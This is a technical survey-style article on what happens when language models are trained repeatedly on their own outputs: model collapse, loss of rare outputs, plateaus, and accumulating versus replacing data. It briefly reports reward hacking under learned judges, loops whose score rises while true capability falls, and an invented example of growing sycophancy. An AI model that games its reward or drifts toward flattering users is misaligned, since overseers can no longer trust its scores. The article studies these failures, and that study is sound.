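# What happens when self-training and self-rewarding loops run for many iterations

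## How these loops work and what counts as a long run

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on data that the model, or an earlier version of it, produced. In self-rewarding training, the model also scores its own outputs, and those scores determine which outputs are reinforced. Both usually run as loops, in which each newly trained model produces the next batch of data and is then trained on it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) includes this repetition in its definition. The definition also requires that no person label or correct data once the loop is running, though it allows the use of outside tools and other models.

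Developers turned to such loops because expert-written training data was expensive and human feedback becomes less informative as models approach human skill. By July 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) had collected 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. About three quarters of the papers were from that year.

Repetition also makes these systems hard to study. Each round trains the model on the previous round's mistakes as well as its successes. Over many rounds, the model may lose its rarer outputs (model collapse), stop improving, or break down suddenly, or its behavior and what its judge rewards may gradually shift. Many experiments stop after two or three rounds, but readers take them as evidence of what a longer run would do.

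### One round

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, fix those probabilities. In one round of a loop, the model answers a set of prompts, a scorer grades or filters the answers, and training moves the weights towards the answers that did well. Yang and colleagues write this as three operations. In compact form, with $\theta_t$ for the weights after round $t$ and $D$ for the data the loop begins with:

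$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathcal{O}\big(\theta_t,\ \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{G}(\theta_t, D))\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ generates answers, $\mathcal{R}$ assigns them rewards and $\mathcal{O}$ optimises the weights. $\mathcal{G}$ then uses the new weights, so the training data change whenever the model does.

In *Better, Faster*, for example, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to answer medical exam questions. They started with 1,000 worked solutions written by a much stronger model, plus about 8,300 further questions for which they supplied only the final answer. The small model wrote ten solutions to each of these further questions, a program kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, and the team trained on those together with the original 1,000. The resulting model then wrote the solutions for the next round. An easy question can contribute ten correct solutions and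 a hard one none, so the model trains mostly on questions it can already answer. The largest model in the study, with 7 billion weights, failed all ten attempts on more than 500 questions.

How the weights move depends on the form the scores take. If the scorer only keeps or discards, the usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the kept text token by token. If the scorer ranks answers, it yields preference pairs, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the new model $\pi_\theta$ to widen this gap, measured against the model $\pi_t$ that began the round:

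$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_t(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_t(y^-|x)}$$

If the scorer gives numbers, reinforcement learning can use them to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 answers to each question and gave each answer an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

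### Where loops differ

The most important difference between loops is what does the scoring. Chen and colleagues rank the options from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, tests that run the model's code, learned judges (including language models that grade text), and the model's own confidence or agreement with itself. In the papers they surveyed, the strength of demonstrated improvement follows this order, though they call that a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. After a single round, the difference in results can be very small. Zhong and colleagues found that one round raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 69.2% with the true answers, and to 68.6% when they used each model's own most frequent answer instead.

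Loops also differ in whether they replace old data, training each round only on the newest generated data, or accumulate it, keeping the data from every round. *EVO-WAM* (2026), on robot models that predict both video and actions, describes an accumulating loop in which round $r$ trains on the original data plus all the data retained from rounds 1 to $r$. The medical loop falls between the two, keeping the 1,000 original solutions but dropping those generated in earlier rounds.

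Each round can start from the latest model or go back to the original one and train it afresh on the new data. The evidence on which works better is split. *LLM2LLM* (2024) reports up to 9% better accuracy from restarting, and suggests that continued training overfits, or memorises, a small starting dataset. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a model that started from an already fine-tuned version reached on average only 96% of the performance of one that started from the base model. But in *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning* (2024), which used problems that combine images and text, continuing scored 57.2% on an outside test, against 55.1% for a method that restarts. That study had about 180,000 labelled examples, so overfitting was probably less of a threat. The choice also affects drift, because a loop that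 restarts can pass a new habit to the next round only through the generated data, while a loop that continues also passes it on through the weights.

Finally, loops differ in what they receive from outside. Yang and colleagues distinguish loops that receive questions with answers, only questions, or neither. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a loop in which the model writes new problems every round, and any that repeat earlier ones are removed. Outside help can also come from the starting data, where it is easy to overlook. Zhong and colleagues compared starting with the stronger model's worked solutions to starting with solutions the small model wrote itself after seeing three of the stronger model's as examples. The two versions began almost level, at 49.0% and 48.7%. After one round, the version that started with the stronger model's solutions had gained 6.7 points and the other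 1.5.

### What researchers measure

The most common score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single answer. A related score, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ sampled answers is right, so it also captures abilities the model shows only occasionally.

Other measures describe the model's probabilities. Entropy, $-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible outputs. A model that gives two answers equal odds has an entropy of 0.69 (in natural-log units), and one that gives them 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were picking among 20 equally likely tokens. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, measures how far probabilities $p$ have moved from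 probabilities $q$. In the two-answer example, moving from even odds to 99% and 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.64. Many training methods subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model close to a reference version.

### Two ways of counting time

Studies of model collapse and of preference training measure the length of a run in rounds, often between 2 and 10. In online reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing fresh answers as it trains, length is measured in gradient steps (single updates of the weights), and runs last for hundreds or thousands of them. A round does not correspond to a fixed number of gradient steps.

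DeepSeek-AI's training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows why the number of rounds depends on what is counted. The run lasted 10,400 steps. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and the team split each batch into 16 updates, so the model generated new answers about 650 times. Every 400 steps, the team also replaced the reference model used in the KL penalty with the latest version, dividing the run into 26 stretches. A reader could fairly count 10,400, 650 or 26 rounds. Because the reference model changes, the penalty limits how far the model can move from a recent version of itself, but not how far it can end up from where it began.

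Liu and colleagues held training at 10,000 steps and varied how many questions the model worked through before the next round began, from the whole set down to a sixteenth of it. Accuracy on problems like the training ones was 42.2% with the longest rounds, 43.1% with rounds of a half or a quarter of the set, and 41.0% with the shortest. They point out that a loop with short rounds becomes online reinforcement learning if it carries over both the weights and the optimiser's internal state. *SELF* (2023) compared one round with three on the same total number of prompts, and three rounds scored slightly higher, at 29.6% against 28.4%. In these two experiments, the number of rounds had a small effect of its own.

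Whether a run counts as long also depends on the scorer, and with a learned judge a few hundred steps may already be long. DeepSeek-AI trained for 10,400 steps using rules that checked answers in mathematics and code. In a later stage of training its main model, it used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing better work.

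Few studies follow a loop long enough to show what happens over many rounds. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), Huang, Wan and colleagues surveyed 56 self-improvement loops for robots and self-driving cars. Most had results for a single round or no stated number of rounds, and only two had published results for every round.

### Four shapes

Those studies that do run longer show four broad patterns.

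One possible outcome is that the model keeps improving. Over 10,400 steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass@1 on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The loop had outside help throughout, because known answers determined the reward. Scores also jumped at about step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length.

A loop can also plateau, meaning that the gain per round shrinks towards zero. When Zhong and colleagues extended their runs from three rounds to five, their own method kept improving, but by less each time. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) counts a run as having plateaued when the smoothed gain per unit of added data stays below a small threshold for a whole window of consecutive readings. Three rounds are barely enough to fill such a window. The paper adds that a flat score may mean only that the test has stopped being informative.

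Scores can also rise and then fall. This happened to two older methods in the same five-round comparison, and Zhong and colleagues suspect overfitting to easy examples. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a more severe case in programming, where performance rises and then collapses although the task stays the same. Chen and colleagues note that performance sometimes fell almost to zero, even though the reward was a verifiable pass or fail.

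The last pattern, slow drift under a steady score, is the easiest to miss. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy improved round after round while pass@k declined, meaning that the model's best guess got better as its range of workable answers narrowed. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a loop can accept a series of updates that each raise the score on a time-limited test, even as the number of tasks the system can solve given enough time goes down. For example, if an agent can solve eight tasks out of ten but only two within the time limit, an update that speeds up one of the slow solutions and breaks another raises the score from two to three and lowers the true count from eight to seven. Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in driving simulations, where the loop's score showed a gain in 10 of 45 rounds in which a judge outside the loop found a loss.

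The invented scores below show how little three rounds can say about which pattern is under way.

| Shape | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued gain: score (%) | 40 | 46 | 50 | 53 | 58 | 67 |
| Plateau: score (%) | 40 | 46 | 50 | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| Rise then fall: score (%) | 40 | 47 | 51 | 53 | 48 | 21 |
| Slow drift: score (%) | 40 | 46 | 50 | 53 | 54 | 54 |
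| Slow drift: answers that side with the user (%) | 30 | 32 | 33 | 35 | 38 | 49 |

On a test of 500 questions, the usual 95% margin for a difference between two models is about six points, so the four loops' scores are indistinguishable at round 3. By round 10, the scores identify two of the loops, but not the plateau or the drift. Running those two longer would not help, because their scores never separate. They differ only in the bottom row, the tendency to side with the user, which an experimenter would have to think to measure. In the drifting loop, this tendency grows by 5% of its current value each round. It has risen five points by round 3, which is still within the margin of error, and nineteen by round 10.

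## How errors build up when each model learns only from the last

The simplest loop has no judge and replaces its training data every round, so the original data affect later models only through what earlier models happened to generate.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of how errors build up from one model to the next. It divides model collapse into an early stage, when the model loses rare outputs, and a late stage, when its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and usually vary much less.

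### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. The main one comes from finite samples. If a model would write a certain sentence once in 10,000 answers, a batch of 1,000 probably won't contain it, and the next model will have no example of it to learn from.

Another error occurs when a model has too little capacity to represent the data, however much data there is. For example, a single bell curve can't match data with two humps. Without other sources of error, this one occurs only once, because the next model can copy the single hump exactly.

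The last kind of error comes from the training method, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data and a large enough model. If this shifts the model in the same direction every round, the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Random sampling errors partly cancel, so they grow more slowly at first, roughly with the square root of that number.

The three sources of error also interact. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a more flexible model may correct for sampling noise, or may fit the noise and pass it on to the next model.

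### Why the spread of outputs shrinks

The effect of finite samples is easiest to see in a model that consists of only two numbers, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Each round draws $n$ values from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve under which those values are most probable. Its estimate of the variance is

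$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the sample. This estimate is too low on average. Measured from the true mean $\mu$, the squared distances would add up to $n\sigma^2$ on average. Measuring from $\bar{x}$ instead lowers the total by $n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$, which averages $\sigma^2$. That leaves $(n-1)\sigma^2$, and dividing by $n$ gives $(1-1/n)\sigma^2$. The next round starts from the reduced variance and loses the same fraction again, so after $t$ rounds

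$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 values per round, 97% of the variance remains on average after 3 rounds, 37% after 100 and 0.7% after 500.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias, and the variance averaged over many runs then stays constant. Almost every single run still shrinks towards zero. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write each round as multiplication by a random factor:

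$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \sigma_t^2\cdot\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

Here $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is the sum of $n-1$ squared draws from a standard bell curve. The factor averages 1, but under repeated multiplication a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. A run that gains 50% in one round and loses 50% in the next keeps 75% of its variance. The logarithm of the factor averages about $-1/(n-1)$, so a typical run's variance shrinks roughly as $e^{-t/(n-1)}$ over $t$ rounds. A shrinking minority of runs with very large variances keeps the average from falling. With 100 values per round, about 24% of runs still have at least their original variance after 100 rounds, and about 6% after 500.

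The table shows the share of the original variance that remains when $n=100$. The typical run is the median.

| Rounds | Maximum likelihood: average | Maximum likelihood: typical run | Unbiased: average | Unbiased: typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 94% | 100% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 100% | 0.6% |

Shumailov and colleagues proved the general result for the unbiased estimator. If the sample size stays fixed, the variance falls to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean takes a random step every round, and later rounds do not correct for it. The proof covers pure replacement, in which all the data come from the newest model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues clarified this in *Author Correction* (2025) after a misprint in the original article.

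Collapse "with probability 1" is guaranteed only over an unlimited run, and it may take very many rounds. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed to reach a given small variance grows roughly in proportion to $n$. With a million values per round, 100 rounds remove only about 0.01% of the average variance. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the variance survives if, and only if, the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

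The bell curve therefore cannot explain why real models trained on large samples deteriorate within ten rounds. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* and describe a faster effect in image generators. When each model trained only on the previous model's images, a loop that began with 32,768 real photographs produced new images at first, but after several rounds it could only copy its training images. A loop that began with 1,024 photographs copied from the first round. The generated images bunched into tight clusters while the range they covered stayed fairly stable, so a measure of overall spread would have missed most of the change.

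### How rare outputs disappear

Rare outputs can vanish long before the overall spread shrinks. Suppose a model is just a table of frequencies copied from the latest sample of $n$ outputs. An output that appears once per sample on average has a chance of $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%, of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, the new table gives it a probability of zero, and no later round can produce it.

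If it does appear, say twice, the next sample will contain two copies on average. For large samples, this works as though each copy independently left a random number of descendants, averaging one. The output has disappeared by round $t$ if the line of every first-round copy has died out in the $t-1$ rounds since. Writing $q_t$ for the chance of this, with $q_0=0$,

$$q_t = e^{-(1-q_{t-1})}$$

The chance of loss, $q_t$, is 37% after one round, 53% after two, 63% after three and 84% after ten. An output that starts with $m$ expected copies disappears only if all $m$ lines die out, and the probability of that is $q_t^m$. With ten copies, it is 1% after three rounds, 18% after ten and 82% after a hundred. Suresh and colleagues, who derived this recursion, conclude that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. Their bounds also fitted simulations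 in which simple models of word sequences were trained on Wikipedia text and generated a million tokens per round.

If the process runs long enough, only one output remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. An output that starts with a 1% share ends with the whole distribution in one run out of a hundred and disappears in the other 99, so its average share across runs stays at 1%, just as the average variance stayed constant.

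Unlike a frequency table, a neural network gives every token some probability, so a phrase that has disappeared from the generated data can reappear by chance. But those data no longer contain information about how common the phrase used to be. Restoring its original frequency requires outside data or a restart from older weights that still encode it.

### The first language-model experiments

The language-model experiments that Shumailov and colleagues published in July 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. They used OPT-125m, a 2022 Meta model with 125 million weights, which was small even then. The training data were Wikipedia articles from the wikitext2 collection. Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on them from 115 to 34.

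The team then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on the results. They continued to generation 9 and repeated the whole experiment five times. With no real text in the later training sets, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. This was a substantial decline, but the models still predicted Wikipedia far better than the original OPT-125m had before any training on it. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

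Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with church architecture, generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits of different colours. Over the rounds, the models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which fits the loss of rare outputs. They also wrote more text that the first model would almost never have produced. Sampling from a frequency table cannot create such outputs, so they must come from the models' own errors. A penalty on repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

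The way these models generated text also contributed. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the most probable, instead of drawing tokens at random. This over-represents likely text even before any sampling error arises. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared six ways of generating text up to generation 9. Collapse was most severe with beam search and with always taking the most likely token, where quality fell quickly at first and then levelled off. With random sampling, quality fell at a roughly steady rate.

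Even a mild preference for likely text grows with each round of training. Drayson and colleagues saw diversity fall by 70% at a temperature of 0.9, a setting that raises each token's probability to the power $1/0.9$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If each new model learned the resulting distribution perfectly, a 2-to-1 preference between two tokens would become 2.6 to 1 after three rounds and 7.3 to 1 after ten. This growth doesn't come from sampling error, so a larger sample would not slow it.

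Some reports of fast collapse may come from a software setting, the fixed random seed. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) ran a three-round loop, each round training a fresh copy of StableLM-2-1.6B (1.6 billion weights) on 2,100 texts from its predecessor. The share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when every round used the same seed, but ended at 0.95 when the seed changed each round. With the seed fixed, the generation software, vLLM, gave every prompt in a batch the same random draws. These favoured the same tokens at the same positions in unrelated texts, training made those tokens more likely, and the next round's identical draws favoured them again.

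With a separate seed for every prompt, this fast loss disappeared from all seven models that had shown it, but other damage remained. Five of the eight models Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, with perplexity rising by between a third and about double in three rounds. The other three became incoherent, though almost every four-word sequence they wrote was unique. Liu and Han also found signs of the same seeding pattern in the released data of one published study of model collapse, but did not establish how far it affected that study's results. The seeding pattern cannot explain the OPT-125m results, because those came from beam search, which makes no random draws.

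### Larger models

By 2026, some studies had reported collapse and others steady self-improvement. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* that the two groups of studies differed in several ways at once. Studies reporting improvement tended to use strong models, carefully designed data and benchmark tests, while those reporting collapse tended to use small models, plain text generation and perplexity. Nakamura and colleagues therefore combined strong models with plain text generation and measured both benchmark performance and perplexity.

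The experiment used the 7 and 13 billion weight versions of OLMo-2, an open model family whose original training text is public. In each round, the current model wrote a billion tokens and was then trained further on them. Its prompts were 0, 3 or 64 tokens from the original training text. The benchmark score below is an average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

| Model, real tokens per prompt | Score at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Perplexity at start | Perplexity after round 3 |
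|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 0 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 7 billion, 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.99 |
| 7 billion, 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 12.01 |
| 13 billion, 0 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.24 |
| 13 billion, 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 10.07 |
| 13 billion, 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.12 |

The average score fell in every round of every version, by 0.9 to 2.2 points in total. Nakamura and colleagues call this model collapse, but the decline was slow, and three rounds are too few to tell whether it would speed up or level off. Perplexity improved once, contrary to their statement that it never did, when the larger model without prompts went from 9.61 to 9.32 in the first round before getting worse. This may be measurement noise, since a separate comparison in the same study found a slight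 worsening at that point, from 10.50 to 10.60.

Filtering did not improve the score either. The team had the smaller model generate three times as much text as needed, sorted it by the model's own perplexity, and trained on the lowest, middle or highest third. After one round, the middle third kept the score at its starting value of 59.9, the lowest third gave 59.8, and the highest third gave 59.5, the same as training without a filter. The team did not test filters on the larger model or over more rounds.

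A control experiment makes it unlikely that the training settings caused the losses. Training on a billion tokens of real text from the corpus used in OLMo-2's next training stage raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3. Training the larger model on its own text lowered its score to 64.5. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the quality of the generated text. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare generated samples with original training text. For text the smaller model generated without prompts, GPT-4o preferred the generated sample in 11% of comparisons in round 1 and in 1.4% by round 3. The diversity of the generated text was not consistently related to the benchmark scores.

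### Whether improvement needs outside intelligence

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that naive self-training itself causes collapse, even when the starting model is not weak. Their results support this for plain text generation at these two sizes. They also conclude that successful self-improvement probably owes its gains to human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence". This does not follow from their experiments, because none of them included such a pipeline. A direct test would run the same OLMo-2 models with designed prompts, then with a filter, then with correct answers, to see which addition turned the loss into a gain.

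The phrase also covers very different kinds of help. Correct answers and test results give the model information it may not have. A choice of prompts or sampling settings reflects human judgement but doesn't show which outputs are right. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, used only the second kind. They collected about 10,000 programming problems and had a model write one solution to each. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then trained the model on the rest without checking whether the solutions worked. After one round, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 55.3% of the problems on a programming benchmark, up from 42.4%. All six models they tried improved by at least 2.1 points.

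Their explanation depends on the sampling settings. At some points in a program only one token is correct, and cutting off unlikely tokens when generating the training data removes errors there. At other points several approaches would work, and a higher temperature preserves those alternatives. Without training, adjusting the original model's temperature gave at most 43.5%. The gain therefore required training with well-chosen sampling settings, but no outside judgement of the answers. If choosing a temperature counts as external intelligence, so does Nakamura and colleagues' choice of prompt length, and the claim no longer separates the loops that improve from those that collapse.

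Other evidence supports a narrower claim, that outside knowledge makes the gains larger. For instance, the medical loop of Zhong and colleagues improved far more in its first round when it started with solutions from a stronger model.

A single round also doesn't show whether training on unchecked outputs keeps working. *SPECTRUM* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this over five rounds with a 1.5-billion-weight programming model. In each round, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 291 tasks and trained on all of them, including the failures. With ordinary sampling, pass@1 rose from 37.9% to 41.5%. With sampling settings based on those of Zhang and colleagues, pass@1 fell by nearly two points over the five rounds, so that recipe does not work for every model and run length.

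Long and colleagues also counted how many structurally different correct programs the model produced in 64 attempts at a task. Under ordinary sampling, this count fell from 12.8 to 8.5 and pass@64 fell from 72.0% to 70.4%, while pass@1 rose. The model was losing its less common solutions. This was a single training run, however, and programs with different structures may use the same algorithm.

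## What changes when data accumulate instead of being replaced

The proofs of collapse in the previous section assume that every round discards the earlier data. A loop can instead keep the original data and add each new batch to them, which is closer to how text builds up on the internet. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved for a simple model that this change alone stops the error from growing without limit. Researchers still disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently.

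### Why the error stops growing

The proof uses linear regression, which predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. The true weights are $w^*$, and each observed $y$ contains random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ real examples. It then produces new $y$ values for the inputs in those examples, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from these new values.

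Taken alone, a batch gives an estimate equal to the weights that generated it plus a random error, $e_n$ for batch $n$. Under replacement, that estimate is the new model:

$$w_n = w_{n-1} + e_n$$

The errors are independent and equally large on average, so their squares add up. After $n$ fits, the expected squared error is $n$ times that of the first model, as Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe proved earlier.

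Under accumulation, the new model is the average of all $n$ batch estimates. The first $n-1$ of them average to $w_{n-1}$, since that is how the previous model arose, and the newest one is $w_{n-1}+e_n$. Therefore

$$w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,w_{n-1} + (w_{n-1}+e_n)}{n} = w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

The new error counts for only $1/n$ as much as before, or $1/n^2$ once squared. Adding up all the fits gives

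$$\text{error after } n \text{ fits} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The fraction in front is the expected error of the first model, which is the unit of error in the table below. The infinite sum $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The first fit uses only real data, so three fits correspond to two rounds of the loop.

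| Fits | Replacement | Replacement with growing batches | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The column for growing batches controls for dataset size. An accumulating loop trains on more data every round, and that might be the whole reason it does better. The control loop discards old data but generates $n$ times as many examples for fit $n$ as for the first, so both loops train on sets of the same size. Fit $n$ then adds only $1/n$ of a unit of squared error, but the total, $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$, still grows without limit. The growth is slow, and the error takes more than 12,000 fits to reach ten units.

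When data accumulate, more than half of the eventual extra error is present by the third fit. Researchers can estimate this kind of error reasonably well from a short run if the loop accumulates data, but only poorly if it replaces them.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same constant for the bell curve. With 100 values per round, an accumulating loop keeps 98.4% of the original variance on average, however long it runs. The mean's squared error ends up at 1.64% of the original variance, or 1.64 times the squared error of the first estimate. Single runs stay near these averages because each new batch changes the growing pool less and less.

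Accumulation also protects rare outputs. In the earlier frequency-table example, an output with one expected copy per sample had an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds of replacement. Under accumulation, its original copy stays in the pool, so it cannot disappear, though its share can shrink. There is about a 5% chance that ten batches in a row leave it out, which would reduce its share to an eleventh of its original value.

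These results depend on errors that point in a new random direction each round. Suppose instead that the training method shifts every model's output by the same amount $b$. Replacement adds the full $b$ each round, while accumulation adds $b/n$ at fit $n$, and the sum of these smaller shifts again grows without limit. After 100 fits, the total shift is $99b$ under replacement and about $4.2b$ under accumulation. Accumulation greatly slows the drift caused by a constant bias but doesn't stop it, which also matters for loops whose judge has a constant preference.

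### Language, molecule and image models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether real generative models behave the same way. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These stories count as real data here because they came from outside the loop. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model trained either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far. The table gives perplexity on the original kind of story, converted from the published losses.

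| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Fourth, replacement with growing batches | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 18.4 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | not run | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | not run | not run |

As in the regression, growing batches slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Varying the first model's quality by training it for more or less time did not change this pattern.

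Perplexity improved under accumulation, but probably because later models had more training. Each model went through its data only once, so a larger pool meant more gradient steps. When the team used a fifth of the stories, the first model had a perplexity of 12.9, and the fourth model under accumulation had 9.8. Training the first model on the same real stories three times lowered its perplexity to 7.3. Adding the loop's own stories therefore helped less than repeating the real ones. The accumulation figures stop at the fourth model, so they can't establish a limit on their own.

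Kazdan and colleagues ran a longer test with larger models. They fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights on about 12,500 instruction-following examples, and repeated the process for up to ten fits. Loss on the real data rose when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated.

Results for other kinds of data were less uniform. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a model to generate the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, starting from 40,000 real shapes. When data accumulated, the error stayed roughly constant over eight fits. When data were replaced, the error jumped in the first round of training on generated shapes and then rose little further, whereas the regression predicts steady growth.

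With photographs of faces, replacing the data eventually led the model to produce a single face. Accumulating the data preserved major differences between faces, but the error still rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, but it now rarely generated them unprompted. The proof for linear regression does not predict a continuing rise in error, although a constant bias in the image model could cause one.

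### When the training budget is fixed

Full accumulation takes more compute each round, and the hundredth model trains on 100 times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a version that keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of constant size. The share of original data in that sample shrinks every round.

They tried this on bell curves, a more flexible method of estimating distributions, linear regression, language models trained from scratch, and instruction-tuned language models. In all five cases, the error was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

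A rough calculation for the mean of a bell curve shows why. The pool still dilutes each new batch, which limits the errors from earlier rounds. But each model adds the sampling error of its own small training set, and that error no longer shrinks as the pool grows. The total error therefore levels off at about 2.9 units instead of 1.64. The protection comes from keeping the original data available to sample from, so a loop that keeps only its most recent batches eventually loses that protection.

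Kazdan and colleagues also found that when real data were scarce, adding a small amount of generated data could reduce the error on real data, for example by filling gaps between the few real points. Adding any generated data increased the error when real data were plentiful.

### How much new real data a loop needs

Even when its error is limited, a loop may never correct it. If the first sample is misleading, later models inherit its mistakes, and generated data contain nothing that could reveal them. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) worked out how much new real data a loop needs to recover the true distribution. They studied an accumulating loop that estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve in any number of dimensions. Each new batch mixes real and generated examples, which the model cannot distinguish.

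Their result is that the estimates converge on the true values if, and only if,

$$\frac{(1-\alpha_1)\,n_b(1)}{N_2}+\frac{(1-\alpha_2)\,n_b(2)}{N_3}+\frac{(1-\alpha_3)\,n_b(3)}{N_4}+\dots=\infty$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the expected share of generated examples in the batch added at round $t$, so $1-\alpha_t$ is the expected share of new real examples. The batch contains $n_b(t)$ examples, and the pool contains $N_{t+1}$ after the batch is added. Each term is therefore the expected fraction of the enlarged pool that is newly added real data. The loop recovers the truth if the sum of these fractions grows without bound.

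With equal batches, the fraction $n_b(t)/N_{t+1}$ shrinks roughly as $1/t$. If 1% of each batch is real, the sum behaves like $0.01\times(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots)$, which grows without bound, so the loop eventually recovers the truth. If the only real data are the initial data, every term is zero and the loop never recovers the truth, but the mean squared error of the estimated mean stays between one and two times its value for the first model.

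The share of real data can even fall towards zero, provided it falls slowly. At round $t$, a share of $1/\sqrt{t}$ is too little, while $1/\ln(t+2)$ is enough. At round 10,000, these shares are 1% and about 11%.

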